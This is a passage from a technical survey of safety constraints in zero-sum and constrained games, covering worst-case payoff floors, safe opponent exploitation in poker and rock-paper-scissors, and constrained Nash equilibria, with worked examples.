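Without the last two lines, this is the ordinary program for a zero-sum game. The floor adds one variable for each row of F and one inequality for each of the opponent's sequences, so the program's size is still linear in the size of the game tree. In the running example, r and q are single numbers, and the program maximises r subject to r ≤ 3p − 1, r ≤ 1 − 2p, q ≤ 1 − p, q ≤ 0.5 + 0.5p and q ≥ 0.65.

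The vectors r and q never appear in the same inequality. The program therefore computes the two worst cases separately, as if the restricted player faced two opponents, one minimizing the main payoff and the other minimizing the side payoff. The restricted player has to choose a single x that works against both.

There is only one opponent, who can play only one strategy at a time. At p = 0.35 this makes no difference, because column 1 is the worst column for both payoffs. At p = 0.30 the two attackers would choose different columns. Column 1 gives a main payoff of −0.10 and a side payoff of 0.70, while column 2 gives 0.40 and 0.65. The guarantees are therefore −0.10 and 0.65, but no opponent can inflict both at once.

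### The same floor in Constrained CFR

For games too large for a linear program, the floor also fits the learning algorithm of Davis and colleagues, which accepts any convex limit f(x) ≤ 0. Here the limit is

f(x) = θ − min over y of xᵀBy.

(This function f is unrelated to the vector f above.) A minimum of linear functions is concave, so subtracting it from θ gives a convex function. It has kinks where the opponent's most damaging strategy changes, and its slope is not unique there. The algorithm can instead use a subgradient, the slope of any flat surface that touches the function from below.

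A best response supplies one. In each round, the algorithm finds a strategy y_B that minimises the side payoff against the current x, and −By_B is then a subgradient. Nothing restricts the side attacker's strategy, so one backward pass through the game is enough to find y_B. The restricted player then updates against

Ay + λBy_B,

where y is the main opponent's current strategy and λ is the multiplier on the floor. The rest of Constrained CFR stays the same.

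In the running example, suppose the main opponent plays column 1. While p is above 1/3, the side attacker also picks column 1, and λ pushes p down as it did under the stand-in. If p drops below 1/3, the side attacker switches to column 2. Row 1 is then worth 2 + λ and row 2 is worth −1 + 0.5λ, so p rises again, whereas nothing pushed it back up under the stand-in.

Davis and colleagues tested only linear limits, so their experiments don't show how quickly the algorithm converges with this kind of floor. Their condition for a finite multiplier requires some slack in every nonlinear limit, and there is none at the highest feasible floor, which is 2/3 in the running example. In a finite game the condition is still met, because the floor is equivalent to a finite list of linear limits, one for each pure strategy of the opponent, and linear limits need no slack.

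### Games with vector payoffs

The idea of protecting several payoffs separately is older than the algorithms. Shapley (1956), in *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, studied games whose outcomes are lists of quantities, such as men, ships and money, with unknown relative values. In the journal version, which has the same title, Shapley and Rigby (1959) recount that the problem arose when Rigby's operations research group had to analyse a combat situation in which moving forces and hindering their movement were critical.

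In Shapley's model, one player wants every component of the payoff to rise and the other wants every component to fall. A pair of strategies is a strong equilibrium if neither player can improve one component without worsening another, and a weak equilibrium if neither can improve all components at once. Shapley proved that the strong equilibria are exactly the ordinary equilibria of games in which each player's payoff is a sum of the components with positive weights. For weak equilibria, some weights can also be zero. The two players' weights can differ, and then the weighted game is no longer zero-sum.

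These equilibria offer little protection. *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs* (Hamel and Löhne, 2017) gives an example in which the player loses nothing on one row. On the other row, the player loses a unit of one good and gains a unit of the other, and the opponent decides which good is lost. With equal weights the loss and gain cancel out, so the second row is an equilibrium strategy even though the player can lose either good.

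*Solution Concepts in Two-Person Multicriteria Games* (Ghose and Prasad, 1989) contains a direct precursor of the worst-case floor. It gives each strategy a security level for every payoff, which is the amount the strategy guarantees when the opponent tries only to minimize that payoff. A strategy is a Pareto-optimal security strategy if no other strategy has security levels that are all at least as high and at least one that is higher. In the running example, these are the strategies with p between 1/3 and 0.4. Below 1/3, raising p improves both guarantees, and above 0.4, lowering it does. A floor of 0.65 selects p = 0.35 from this range.

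To find Pareto-optimal security strategies, Ghose and Prasad constructed a game in which the opponent has a separate strategy for each payoff and the player's objective is a weighted sum of the payoffs. The linear program can also be seen as a game against several opponents. They proved that any positive weights yield a Pareto-optimal security strategy, and that every such strategy is optimal for some nonnegative weights. *Pareto-optimal security strategies as minimax strategies of a standard matrix game* (1999) later proved that these strategies are exactly the optimal strategies of suitably weighted games.

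Their method lists every combination of columns that the separate opponents could choose. With ten columns and three payoffs, this gives a matrix with 1,000 columns, whereas duality needs only 30 inequalities. Hamel and Löhne credit Fernández and Puerto with showing that linear programming with several objectives can find all of these strategies.

Security and equilibrium can also be incompatible. Ghose and Prasad give a two-by-two game in which no pair of Pareto-optimal security strategies is an equilibrium in Shapley's sense. A game with a floor avoids this problem because the opponent cares only about the main payoff and the restricted player treats the side payoff as a constraint.

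The guarantee holds only on average. Fernandez, Puerto and Monroy (1998) point out that security levels are based on expected values, so a mixed strategy may violate them in actual play. In the running example, the highest floor that can hold on every single play is 0.5, and meeting it requires always playing row 2, which risks a main payoff of −1.

### Floors in security games

The ε-constraint method, a standard technique in optimisation, maximises one payoff while putting floors under the others. *An Extended Study on Multi-Objective Security Games* (Brown, An and colleagues, 2012) applied it to games between a defender and several types of attacker. The motivating case was the Los Angeles metro, which had 70 stations and more than 300,000 passengers on a weekday. The sheriff's department had to deal with terrorists, criminals and fare evaders, who cost the system over $5 million a year.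 It had no obvious way to measure lost fares and lost lives on a common scale, and it told the researchers that it would rather choose from a set of strategies than receive a single answer.

In their model, the defender spreads limited resources over the targets, and each attacker type observes the resulting probabilities and attacks the target it likes best. The defender has a separate payoff for each type. The algorithm first maximises one payoff without any floors. It then sets a floor on another payoff, slightly above the level that payoff has just reached, and solves again. In an example with two payoffs and steps of 5, the first solution gives (100, 10). A floor of 15 on the second payoff leads to (80, 25), a floor of 30 to (60, 60), a floor of 65 to (30, 70) and a floor of 75 to (10, 75). No strategy meets a floor of 80, so the search stops. With more than two payoffs, the search branches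 and raises one floor at a time.

The result is a sample of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no payoff can improve without another getting worse. Brown and colleagues proved that any frontier point the search misses is better than some point it finds by at most one step in each payoff. In tests with two payoffs and a step of 1, the largest shortfall averaged 0.75.

They solved each problem either exactly, by integer programming, or with a faster approximate method. With three payoffs and 100 targets, the basic exact method took 230 seconds to trace the frontier, an improved version took 27 and the approximate method took 4.5. The number of payoffs affected the running time much more than the number of targets did. With only ten targets, both faster methods finished in under 5 seconds for three payoffs, but took more than ten minutes on average for five and failed to finish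 within half an hour for six. Computers are faster now, but the running time still grows exponentially with the number of payoffs, which is a problem for anyone who wants the whole frontier. A designer who already knows the floors has to solve only one of these problems.

Brown and colleagues also compared the frontier with the single solution found by weighting all attacker types equally. With payoffs between −10 and 10, some point on the frontier improved one payoff by 1.81 on average. This figure doesn't include losses in the other payoffs at that point, so it is better evidence that equal weighting leaves out alternatives than that it leads to a bad choice.

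Their floors are weaker than a worst-case floor. They hold if each attacker picks its favourite target and breaks ties in the defender's favour. Because the attackers' choices depend on the defender's strategy, the exact method needs yes-or-no variables for those choices, and the problem is NP-hard. A worst-case floor would require an acceptable payoff at every target, whether or not anyone wants to attack it. That requirement is a set of linear inequalities, so a worst-case floor is easier to compute, but it might make the sheriff's department check tickets at stations that no fare evader would choose.

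### When nobody gains by attacking the side payoff

Hamel and Löhne object more generally that insuring against the worst case in each payoff separately produces "very conservative strategies which make little sense in many cases". The two worst cases may be incompatible, as at p = 0.30, and an opponent who wants to win the main game may have no reason to cause the worst case in the second payoff.

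Changing the main payoffs in the running example shows how bad this can get. B and the floor of 0.65 stay the same, but the main payoffs are now 0 and 3 in row 1, and 1 and 3 in row 2. The opponent loses less in column 1 whichever row the restricted player chooses, so it always plays column 1. Without a floor, the restricted player would always choose row 2 and get 1 in both payoffs. But row 2 has a side payoff of only 0.5 in column 2, so the player must raise p to 0.30 to meet the worst-case floor. This lowers both payoffs against column 1 to 0.70. The player therefore loses 0.30 of each payoff, including the one the floor is supposed to protect, to guard against a move that would leave the opponent at least 2 worse off.

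The objection is much weaker when the opponent can lower the side payoff with little or no loss to its own payoff. In the original running example, the opponent can push the side payoff from 0.66 down to 0.60 without losing anything. This is common, because an opponent who mixes several moves at equilibrium must be indifferent between them. It might then lower the side payoff by accident, or because of a slight preference that the model leaves out.

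A player's side payoff at equilibrium can be lower than the amount it could have guaranteed. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) explains that in a game whose players are not strictly opposed, every Nash equilibrium gives each player at least what it could guarantee against an enemy, so a player who plans for the worst would usually underestimate its prospects. This theorem applies to the payoff that a player is trying to maximise, which for the restricted player is A, not the side payoff. In the unrestricted running example, the equilibrium side payoff is 0.66, slightly below the 2/3 that the player could have guaranteed.

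A worst-case floor also holds when the opponent adapts. Guo proves, for the case B = A, that any rule for choosing strategies from the safe set preserves the floor on average, even against an opponent who adjusts to past play, as long as the opponent cannot foresee the player's random choices. The same reasoning applies to any B, because every strategy in the set meets the floor against every reply. A floor based on a prediction of the opponent may fail if the prediction goes out of date.

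A designer who knows something about the opponent can require the floor to hold only against plausible strategies. The duality argument works for any opponent strategy set defined by linear constraints, so the designer can add constraints that exclude implausible ways of lowering the side payoff. In the modified example, it is enough to assume that the opponent plays column 1 at least 30 percent of the time. Always choosing row 2 then guarantees an expected side payoff of 0.65, and the player keeps the full main payoff of 1 against column 1. If the assumption is wrong, the side payoff can fall to 0.5.

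## A floor on the main payoff itself

A player who can guess how the opponent behaves can use the guess to get a higher payoff than the value of the game. This requires leaving the equilibrium strategy, and a wrong guess can then lead to large losses. The floor therefore applies to the worst case of the main payoff, while the player maximizes that payoff against one particular opponent. This is a worst-case floor with B = A, and it is the most developed special case of a safe set.

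In the running example, suppose the opponent seems to play column 1 every time. The best reply is row 1 every time, which earns 2 if the guess is right and −1 if the opponent switches to column 2. The equilibrium strategy, p = 0.4, earns 0.2 either way, so it gains nothing from the opponent's mistake. Even if the opponent's mistake is small, playing column 1 with probability only 0.45 instead of 0.4, the best reply is still row 1 every time. It earns 0.35, which is 0.15 more than the value of the game, but its worst case is 1.2 below that value.

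### ε-safe strategies

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy ε-safe if its worst-case expected payoff is at most ε below the value of the game. Guo uses the symbol ρ for this allowance, the value slack, and S(ρ) for the set of strategies that respect it. If v is the value of the game,

S(ρ) = {x : min over y of xᵀAy ≥ v − ρ}.

With no slack, the set contains only the strategies that guarantee v, and with enough slack it contains every strategy. Unlike a floor on a side payoff, this floor is always feasible, because an equilibrium strategy meets it for any ρ ≥ 0.

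With ρ = 0.1 in the running example, the player must guarantee 0.1. This requires 3p − 1 ≥ 0.1 and 1 − 2p ≥ 0.1, so p can range from 0.367 to 0.45. Against an opponent who always plays column 1, the player chooses p = 0.45 and earns 0.35 instead of 0.2. If the opponent plays differently, the player still earns at least 0.1 on average. Each further 0.01 of slack adds 0.015 to the profit, so the shadow price of the floor is 1.5. Against an opponent who always plays column 2, the player chooses p = 0.367 and earns 0.267, and the shadow price is 2/3.

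This floor does not protect the side payoff. At p = 0.45, the side payoff against column 1 is only 0.55. The floor allows p from 0.367 to 0.45, while a worst-case floor of 0.65 on the side payoff allows p from 0.30 to 0.35, so no p satisfies both. A player who wants both floors needs a value slack of at least 0.15. With a slack of 0.15, only p = 0.35 satisfies both, and the player has no freedom to adjust p to exploit an opponent.

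### Changing the slack as results come in

A fixed slack of 0.1 can cost 100 over 1,000 rounds if the opponent is better than the player thinks. McCracken and Bowling's method, safe policy selection, therefore adjusts the slack after every round. The player starts with a small budget and repeats three steps:

1. It plays the ε-safe strategy that its model of the opponent rates highest, with ε equal to the current budget.
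2. It observes the opponent's move and updates the model.
3. It adds to the budget the expected payoff of its strategy against that move, minus v, plus a small allowance f(t) for the next round t.

The allowances must be positive, and their average must shrink to zero over time. McCracken and Bowling use f(t) = β/t, where β is the gap between the value of the game and the lowest possible payoff, and set the initial budget to f(1).

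In the running example β is 1.2, so the player can use any strategy in the first round. Suppose it expects column 1 and plays row 1. If the opponent plays column 1, the player earns 1.8 more than the value, and the budget rises to 3.6 after the next allowance of 0.6. If the opponent plays column 2, the player falls 1.2 short and the budget drops to 0.6, which limits p to 0.7. If the opponent then plays column 2 again, the player falls 0.6 short and the budget drops to 0.4, which limits p to 0.6.

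The budget always equals the allowances so far plus the player's expected winnings relative to v. The shortfall in any round is at most the budget, so the total shortfall can never exceed the total of the allowances. After 1,000 rounds of the running example, this bound is about 9, or 0.009 per round. The average shortfall therefore approaches zero in the long run, but the bound on the total keeps growing slowly. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, regard this as the method's main theoretical weakness, because real matches have a finite number of rounds.

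McCracken and Bowling tested the method on rock-paper-scissors, using 24 programs from a competition in which each program tried to predict its opponents. In each test, they applied safe policy selection to one program, left the rest unchanged, and ran 50 tournaments with 1,000 games per match. Fifteen programs scored significantly higher with the method, and none scored significantly lower. The method removes losses but cannot make a bad predictor good. Peterbot, the weakest program, went from −19,674 to 101, while Iocaine Powder, the strongest, went from 4,123 to 4,116.

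They also tried Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that shifts probability between the program's advice and random play according to past results. In theory Hedge has the stronger guarantee, because in the long run it does as well as the better of the two, while safe policy selection is not guaranteed to do as well as a good predictor. But in the tournaments Hedge significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger programs. One possible reason is that safe policy selection can choose any strategy within the budget, while Hedge can only mix the two it receives.

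### Restricted Nash response

Finding the best strategy in S(ρ) means solving a linear program about as large as the game, which Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, considered infeasible even for moderately sized games. They leave the player's strategies unrestricted and change the game so that the opponent must follow the model with probability m and may do anything otherwise. The player's strategy in an equilibrium of this game is called a restricted Nash response. At m = 0 it is an equilibrium strategy of the original game, and at m = 1 it is a best response to the model.

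*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) describes the construction as two copies of the original game joined by a chance move that only the opponent sees. In one copy the opponent follows the model, and in the other the opponent plays freely. The free opponent knows that the player is preparing for the model and takes advantage of it, so the resulting strategy differs from a best response to a blend of the model and an equilibrium strategy. Because the changed game is an ordinary zero-sum game, counterfactual regret minimisation can solve it.

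If y₀ is the model, the restricted Nash response maximises

m · xᵀAy₀ + (1 − m) · min over y of xᵀAy.

Johanson and colleagues prove that for any m above 0 the response is also the best ε-safe strategy against the model for some ε. This holds when ε is the response's own exploitability, because any other strategy with exploitability at most ε does at least as well on the second term. If it also did better on the first, the response would not maximise the sum. Comparing the response with an equilibrium strategy in the same way shows that the response's exploitability is at most m/(1 − m) times how much more it makes against the model than the equilibrium strategy does. At m = 0.5, its exploitability is therefore no larger than that extra profit.

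However, the formula is a weighted sum, and it has the same defect that weights had for own-strategy limits. In the running example, if the model always plays column 1, the response is p = 0.4 for every m below 0.4 and p = 1 for every m above 0.4. The safe strategy for ρ = 0.1, p = 0.45, appears only at exactly m = 0.4, where it ties with every other p from 0.4 to 1. The threshold at least depends sensibly on the model. If the model plays column 1 with probability 0.45, the response stays at p = 0.4 until m reaches 0.89, because there is little to gain from moving.

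Larger games have more intermediate strategies, and poker shows why these are useful. Johanson and colleagues first computed near-best responses to seven poker programs from observed hands, typically five million per program. They measured results in thousandths of a small bet per hand. The response to a weak program called A60 beat it by 2,170, whereas an equilibrium strategy beat it by only 93. But the same response lost to every other program, including a loss of 701 to one called A80, close to the 750 a player loses by folding every hand. The responses built for the other six programs all lost even to A60.

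Restricted Nash responses gave up much less. When Johanson and colleagues varied m, giving up a little profit against the model greatly reduced exploitability. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured the same pattern in Leduc Hold'em, the six-card poker game. Against an opponent who called far too often, a response with m = 0.5 captured 46 percent of the possible gain with 6 percent of the exploitability of a full best response. These figures assume a perfect model. For imperfect models, Johanson and Bowling, in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, let m differ between the opponent's decisions, so that the player can rely on the model most where there is the most data.

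### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Both methods can leave the player below the value of the game. In 2011 Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm conjectured that any attempt to exploit an opponent must put that value at risk. As Jeary and Turrini recount, Ganzfried and Sandholm disproved their own conjecture in 2015. Their idea was for the player to risk no more than the opponent's mistakes had already yielded.

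A gift, in their terms, is an opponent strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the player, so the opponent loses more than it had to against that equilibrium strategy. The player keeps a running total k of what it has received, starting from zero. After each round of a simple matrix game, k changes by the expected payoff of the player's strategy against the opponent's actual move, minus the game's value v. This is the same update as in safe policy selection, without the allowances. In the next round, the player chooses the strategy in S(k) that does best against its model of the opponent. Since k never falls below zero, the player's expected total payoff is at least v times the number of rounds played.

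The running example contains no gifts, because the opponent does equally well with either column at p = 0.4. The count therefore stays at zero, and the player has to stay at p = 0.4 forever. The same is true of rock-paper-scissors, where random play earns zero against every strategy. Safe policy selection can exploit opponents in these games only because its allowances let it risk some payoff before it has received any gifts.

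The restricted player receives a gift only when the opponent makes an outright mistake. Suppose the opponent also has a third column, which gives the restricted player a main payoff of 1 in both rows. An opponent who wants to win never plays it, so the value of the game is still 0.2. If the opponent plays it once by mistake, the player earns 0.8 more than the value and can raise p to 0.8 in the next round. Against column 1, the player then earns 1.4 and k grows to 2, which is enough to play row 1 with probability 1. Against column 2, the player earns −0.6 and uses up the whole gift, so the two rounds bring in 0.4, twice the value of the game.

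Gifts are harder to count in a sequential game because the player sees what the opponent did on the path the game took, but not what it would have done elsewhere. Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, the player assumes that the opponent's full strategy, including the unseen parts, is the best response consistent with the observed moves and cards. This rule can miss gifts, but on average it never counts more than the player received.

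Their other algorithms use the count differently. One plays an equilibrium strategy until k is at least the exploitability of a best response to the model, then plays that response for as long as k remains large enough. Another waits until the end of the match to use its accumulated gifts. Both avoid the constrained optimisation needed to choose from S(k) in every round, and an ordinary best response takes much less computation.

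### When the value of the game is unknown

All these rules measure losses from v, which nobody knows exactly for the largest games. No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so players solve a simplified version and translate the solution back to the full game. The resulting strategy is usually somewhat exploitable, which means it guarantees less than v. A method that counts gifts but starts from such a strategy would fail to guarantee v even in the first round.

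Jeary and Turrini replace v with the worst case of the strategy the player already has:

v′ = min over y of x₀ᵀAy,

where x₀ is the player's original strategy. They call play prime-safe if it guarantees v′ per round in expectation. The algorithms and the proof carry over with v′ in place of v. The player needs only a best response to its own strategy, which is far easier to compute than an equilibrium.

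The lower reference point also creates gifts where there were none. Suppose the restricted player in the running example knows only how to toss a fair coin (p = 0.5), which guarantees 0. If the opponent picks column 1, the player earns 0.5. Measured from 0, this is a gift of 0.5, and the player can raise p to 0.75 in the next round. A player who knew the equilibrium would have to stay at p = 0.4. The extra freedom comes entirely from a weaker guarantee, since the coin-tosser may end up 0.2 per round below the value of the game, a risk it already ran before it tried to exploit the opponent.

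The same effect shows up in Jeary and Turrini's experiments with a six-card version of Kuhn poker. They solved versions with three, four and five cards and extended the strategies to six. Each player then played 1,000-hand matches against several opponents, with 40,000 repetitions. The first player has the worse position in this game, so even perfect play guarantees only −0.061 per hand.

| Original strategy | Guarantee v′ | Against random play, fixed | Against random play, prime-safe | Against an opponent who turns hostile, fixed | Against an opponent who turns hostile, prime-safe |
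|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with all six cards | −0.061 | 0.141 | 0.270 | −0.041 | −0.035 |
| Solved with three cards | −0.098 | 0.036 | 0.481 | −0.085 | −0.047 |

The hostile opponent played randomly for 100 hands and then switched to a best response. In every round, the prime-safe player chose the best strategy its count allowed. It earned far more against random play when it started from the worse strategy, because its lower guarantee let it take larger risks. It also stayed above v′ against the hostile opponent, but these games are tiny, and a guarantee relative to the player's own strategy is weak if that strategy is weak. The version that saves its gifts for the end did clearly worse than the other two.

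*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) applies a similar standard, adaptation safety, to players who recompute their strategies during play.

### Probing for hidden cards

Jeary and Turrini's players see the opponent's cards after every hand. In real poker, a fold hides them, which biases the data from showdowns. Guo shows that if an opponent facing a bet either folds or calls, and only calls lead to a showdown, the showdown data contain no folds. The estimated probability of folding each hand is then zero whatever the opponent really does, and more data only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer. Two opponents can also have the same public folding rate but require different replies, because one folds weak hands and the other folds strong ones.

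The remedy is to play on to a showdown whenever the opponent doesn't fold, and to work out by subtraction how often it folds each hand. Suppose the opponent holds a strong hand half the time. If probing shows that it holds a strong hand and calls in 40 percent of all deals, it must fold strong hands in the other 10 percent, which is a fifth of the time it has them. Davis and colleagues used a player that moved at random but never folded. It could collect such data, but only the stakes limited its losses. Guo requires every probe to lie in S(ρ) and measures the slack from what a precomputed strategy guarantees, much as in prime-safety.

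The floor then limits how fast the player can learn. For an opponent's information set I, Guo defines the safe observation capacity as

κ(ρ) = max over x in S(ρ) of cᵀx,

where cᵀx is the probability that chance and the player's own moves allow play to reach I. In the running example, suppose the player learns something only when it plays row 1. Its capacity is then 0.4 + ρ/2, until it reaches 1 at ρ = 1.2. More generally, capacity rises with ρ along straight segments that become flatter, because a mixture of two safe probes uses the same mixture of their slacks. The initial slope is the floor's shadow price, here in units of information instead of payoff.

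The number of hands the player needs is roughly proportional to

1 / (κ · π · w²),

where π is the probability that the opponent's own choices lead to I and continue without a fold, and w is the desired margin of error. This assumes that the player can estimate how often the opponent reaches I at least as quickly. If the precomputed strategy never reaches I, capacity starts at zero and is at first proportional to ρ. Halving the slack then doubles the number of hands, while halving the margin of error quadruples it.

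Guo's algorithm, Safe Active De-censoring, plays a fifth of its hands normally and looks for situations where betting frequencies seem to depart from equilibrium. It uses the remaining hands to probe those situations. It then finds the strategy in S(ρ) with the best worst case against all opponents consistent with the data. The certified gain is the improvement this strategy guarantees against those opponents.

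In a simplified poker endgame with an ante of 1, Guo gave the algorithm 10⁶ hands and a slack of 0.5 against a simulated opponent who folded too often in the last betting round. The certified gain was 0.692, compared with 0.485 from public betting data alone and 0.588 from probes aimed at random. The actual gain was 0.810, close to the 0.828 that a player with perfect knowledge could have earned under the same floor. Against an opponent who folded too often one round earlier, the certified gain rose only from 0.045 to 0.093. The algorithm left its strategy unchanged against an equilibrium opponent.

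A slack of 0.5 is generous, since it allows an average loss of half an ante per hand beyond the precomputed strategy's worst case. With a fifth of that slack, 0.1, the certified gain in the first experiment was 0.271, which is 39 percent of the gain at 0.5. The certified gains depend on the opponent not changing while the player collects data, but the floor holds either way.

### Checking each response before playing it

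Li and Huang keep the floor separate from the opponent model in a similar way, but start from the restricted Nash response. The player assumes that the opponent follows an equilibrium strategy until the data show otherwise. It groups similar decisions and tracks how often the opponent chooses each move in each group. The confidence intervals for these frequencies are valid at all times simultaneously, so checking them repeatedly does not raise the chance of a false alarm. The player flags a frequency only when its whole interval lies more than 0.10 from the equilibrium frequency, and then assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows.

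The player computes restricted responses from this cautious model, using a version that applies m at each decision. At set points in the match, it tries higher or lower values of m from a fixed list. Before playing a response, it computes the best counter-strategy to that response in the original game, and discards the response if it could lose more than the budget, which is 0.15 chips per hand in the main experiment. A bad model can therefore reduce the profit but cannot take the player below the floor. The player knows the value of the game only approximately, so any error in that value adds to the permitted loss.

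The main test used 800-hand matches of Leduc Hold'em against 24 scripted opponents. The measured gain is the average over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Gain per hand | Largest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Probe, then best response once winnings confirm a weakness | 0.034 | not measured |
| Best response to the model in half of all hands | 0.227 | 2.04 |
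| Restricted response with m fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The comparison with the third method is the most informative, because that method uses the same model as Li and Huang's and earns about the same. Its exploitability, however, was 13.6 times the budget. A best response to a model close to equilibrium is an extreme strategy, as in the running example, and playing it half the time incurs half its exploitability. Fixing m at 0.5 did nearly as well as Li and Huang's method on both measures, so most of the benefit in this test came from the restricted response rather than from adjusting m. But 0.5 happened to suit the budget. In a smaller test, fixing m at 0.7 led to an exploitability of 0.248.

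Li and Huang also checked 36,000 hands in three small games against opponents designed to defeat the method and found no loss above the computed limit. One opponent recomputed its best response whenever the player changed strategy. The largest expected loss in any hand was 0.063, equal to the limit at the time, whereas the same player without a budget lost 1.79 per hand on average. The limit is by definition the most that any opponent can win, so these checks mainly confirm that the software works.

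Detection is the slow part, because noticing that a frequency has moved from 0.10 to 0.28 takes on the order of 1,000 observations, and an 800-hand match has only tens for each group of decisions. Among 12 opponents whose errors were spread thinly across many decisions, the player acted against one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders worth 1.30 to 1.39 chips per hand, but the player gained nothing from any of them in 800 hands because the relevant situation came up too rarely.

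In Leduc, the safety check took 3 milliseconds, while computing a response took 6.6 seconds. But the check has to search the whole game tree, and Leduc has only 288 information sets. For full-size poker, a player would have to replace the exact check with a bound.

### Losses in single plays

Like a floor on the side payoff, a floor on the main payoff holds only on average. In the running example, the restricted player at p = 0.45 loses 1 in 55 percent of plays against an opponent who always plays column 1, but still averages 0.35. Both rows contain a −1, so no strategy can guarantee more than that in a single play. Requiring a floor above −1 on every play would therefore leave the safe set empty.

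Repeated play makes an overall loss less likely, but only slowly. Against column 2, where the same strategy averages exactly 0.1 per play, the player's total after 100 plays is still negative about 13 percent of the time. Poker has far more variance relative to a player's edge. Johanson and colleagues estimate that a player who is better by a hundredth of a small bet per hand needs over a million hands to be 95 percent certain of finishing ahead.

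The gift count has the same limitation. It uses the expected payoff of the player's mixed strategy, which averages out the luck of the player's own draw, so k can be positive while the player is losing. A player with limited money could go bankrupt while respecting its floor in every round. To prevent that, it would need a separate limit on the probability of large losses.

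## A floor that must hold only at equilibrium

A worst-case floor protects the side payoff even against moves that the opponent has no reason to make, and the restricted player pays for that protection. A weaker requirement is that the floor hold against the strategy the opponent actually plays. The safe set then depends on the opponent:

F(y) = {x : xᵀBy ≥ θ}.

This floor is coupled, because one player's choice changes what the other may do. Safety is now a property of the pair of strategies (x, y), not of either strategy alone.

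### Constrained Nash equilibrium

The matching solution concept is the constrained Nash equilibrium, also known as a generalised Nash equilibrium. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2021), in *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games*, define it for two players with a floor each. Both players must meet their floors, and neither can gain by switching to another strategy that still meets its own floor. If only the restricted player has a floor, the conditions are

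x ∈ F(y),
xᵀAy ≥ zᵀAy for every z in F(y),
xᵀAy ≤ xᵀAw for every opponent strategy w.

A player who could earn more only by breaking its floor therefore has no reason to move.

In the running example, let s be the probability that the opponent plays column 1. The main payoff is 1 − 2p − 2s + 5ps and the side payoff is 0.5 + 0.5p + 0.5s − 1.5ps. The opponent prefers column 1 when p is below 0.4 and column 2 when p is above it. With a floor of 0.65, there are exactly three constrained equilibria:

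| p | s | Main payoff | Side payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

The pair (0.4, 0.4) is the unrestricted equilibrium. Any unrestricted equilibrium that meets the floor is also a constrained equilibrium, since the floor only removes deviations. At (0.4, 0.5), the restricted player could earn 0.5 by always playing row 1, but any p above 0.4 would violate the floor. The pair (0.35, 1) is the solution under the worst-case floor.

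### One game, two values

These equilibria are worth 0.2 or 0.05, so the game no longer has a single value. The minimax theorem does not apply because the safe set F(y) changes with y.

Equilibrium strategies are also no longer interchangeable. In an ordinary zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. Here, if the restricted player aims for the equilibrium (0.4, 0.4) and the opponent aims for (0.35, 1), the result is p = 0.4 against column 1. The main payoff is 0.2, but the side payoff is 0.60, which violates the floor.

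The opponent prefers the equilibrium worth 0.05 and can easily reach it. Starting from (0.4, 0.4), it can switch to column 1 without losing any payoff. The restricted player must then lower p to 0.35 to meet its floor again, which cuts its main payoff to 0.05. An opponent who knows about the floor can therefore use it to reduce the main payoff of the player it was supposed to protect.

The same thing happens if the opponent commits to a strategy first and the restricted player then picks its best safe reply. The opponent's best commitment is column 1, which gives a main payoff of 0.05. *Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints* (2021) studies problems with this order of moves and notes that solving them is a different goal from finding an equilibrium, even in the zero-sum case.

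### From Debreu to Markov games

Gérard Debreu introduced games with coupled constraints in 1952, two years after Nash's equilibrium paper. Each player could have a different constraint, and the strategies available to each player could depend on what the others did. In 1954, Arrow and Debreu used such a game to prove that a competitive economy has an equilibrium. This dependence is natural in an economy, because what a consumer can afford depends on prices.

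Debreu's theorem assumes that every player has a permitted response whatever the others do. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, regard this as restrictive for safety constraints, because some players' violations may leave the others with no permitted response. The theorem also requires the best payoff a player can reach to change continuously with the others' choices, which matters for floors.

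J. B. Rosen removed the first assumption in 1965 for constraints that all players share, but he required the set of permitted strategy combinations to be convex. The set permitted by a floor on xᵀBy is usually not convex. In the running example, row 1 with column 2 gives a side payoff of 1, and so does row 2 with column 1. Halfway between these combinations, each player chooses each action with probability 1/2, and the side payoff is 0.625, below the floor.

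Jordan and Kamgarpour's own theorem no longer needs that convexity. It requires the permitted set to be convex for each player when the others' strategies are fixed. Wherever constraints bind, each player must also have a direction of change that improves all the binding constraints. The permitted combinations of strategies can then form a nonconvex region, or even several separate pieces. But the theorem still covers only shared constraints, which suit physical limits such as the link capacities in one of their simulations, where five players send traffic over a network. Shared constraints work less well with an adversary, because a shared floor forbids the opponent to break it.

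Altman and Shwartz extended individual floors to Markov games in 2000. A Markov game moves between states with probabilities that depend on the players' actions, and each player's payoff accumulates as it does. Their proof, as Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau describe it, represents a player's behaviour by an occupation measure, which records how much time the game spends in each state with each action. Like the sequence form, this makes a player's payoff and floor linear when the other players' strategies are fixed, so a linear program finds the player's best safe reply. A fixed point of these replies is a constrained equilibrium.

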